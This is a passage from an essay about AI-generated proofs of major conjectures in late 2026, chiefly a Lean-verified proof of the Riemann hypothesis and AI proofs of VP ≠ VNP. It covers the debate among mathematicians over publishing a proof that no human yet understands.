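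Forecasters may then have overcorrected. In the week after the announcement, the probability on betting markets that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% was too low. The Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP may not be similar problems for an AI system. Stepanov's method gave Alpöge a working model of the Riemann proof in a simpler setting, and P versus NP may have no such model.

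### A proof that nobody could explain

In August, three months before the announcement, Tao warned that someone might soon produce a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. He proposed that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete "even if it has been formally verified". Alpöge's announcement did not meet this standard. In late November Buzzard said, as quoted by McBurnett, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

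The objection is strongest for problems like the Riemann hypothesis. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize it partly because they expect a proof to require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. Almost everyone already believed the hypothesis was true, so they hoped to learn more from the proof than from its conclusion.

Brian Conrad, Masullo's former adviser, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof the author didn't fully understand. In the Persiflage post, Calegari disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown it away. He argues that a proof once existed only in its author's understanding, but can now exist without it. He compares Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an immense library and takes it off the shelf for everyone to read, although he later agreed with a critic that this makes Alpöge sound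 too passive. He also tells his students that understanding is the goal, and ends his post by saying that the work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin.

Calegari has the better argument about publication. Withholding the code would have delayed the understanding that Tao and Conrad want, and other mathematicians began to work on it immediately. Some of the proof's value also doesn't depend on understanding it. Many published theorems begin by assuming the generalized hypothesis. One of them gives a simple test for primes, which for a 100-digit number involves about 106,000 routine calculations. The verification made that theorem unconditional overnight. (A slower method that needs no assumption has existed since 2002.)

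Tao's objection still applies to how much credit a proof deserves and when the work on a problem is finished. He first reacted to the code in a post on November 20, writing that it seemed to use the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems linking number theory with symmetry. He expected it to take some time to digest, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author about it.

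Progress in the first two weeks was quick but incomplete. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide that reached 265 pages by November 22. It is meant to present the argument in the style of classical number theory, but it derives the main inequality from thirteen numbered hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them. Others produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it assumes, and an interactive map that links the argument to the Lean code. The company Axiom extended the method to the zeta functions of families of number systems, but its result depends on three published theorems that it hasn't yet verified in Lean.

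On December 1 the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof in Cambridge. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians came. Tao had asked for an expert talk by the authors before publication, but Thorne was not an author and spoke eleven days after publication. A talk can convey the main idea of a proof before anyone has understood every step. It is too early to say whether the proof contains the new kind of mathematics that Tao hoped for or mainly connects existing theories.

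### VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that computer scientists had been trying to prove since the late 1970s. It compares two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both combine the same n! products, but the determinant subtracts some of them while the permanent adds them all.

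The signs in the determinant allow cancellations, so a program can compute it in roughly n³ steps. The standard shortcut for the permanent takes about n · 2ⁿ. For n = 30, that is 27,000 steps compared with 32 billion. By the theorem, no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

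Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with Lean versions. People still have to check that the formal statement defines "computing with additions and multiplications" correctly. AI models wrote both proofs, but that doesn't show who chose the approach or how many attempts failed. The timing isn't evidence that the companies worked independently, since OpenAI started working on Navier–Stokes because of a rumor about one team's progress.

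VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP but doesn't imply it. A method that uses only additions and multiplications has to work as a formula for all numbers at once, while an ordinary program can also inspect individual digits and choose its next step based on them. A proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out fast programs of that kind too. P ≠ NP was still open in late November.
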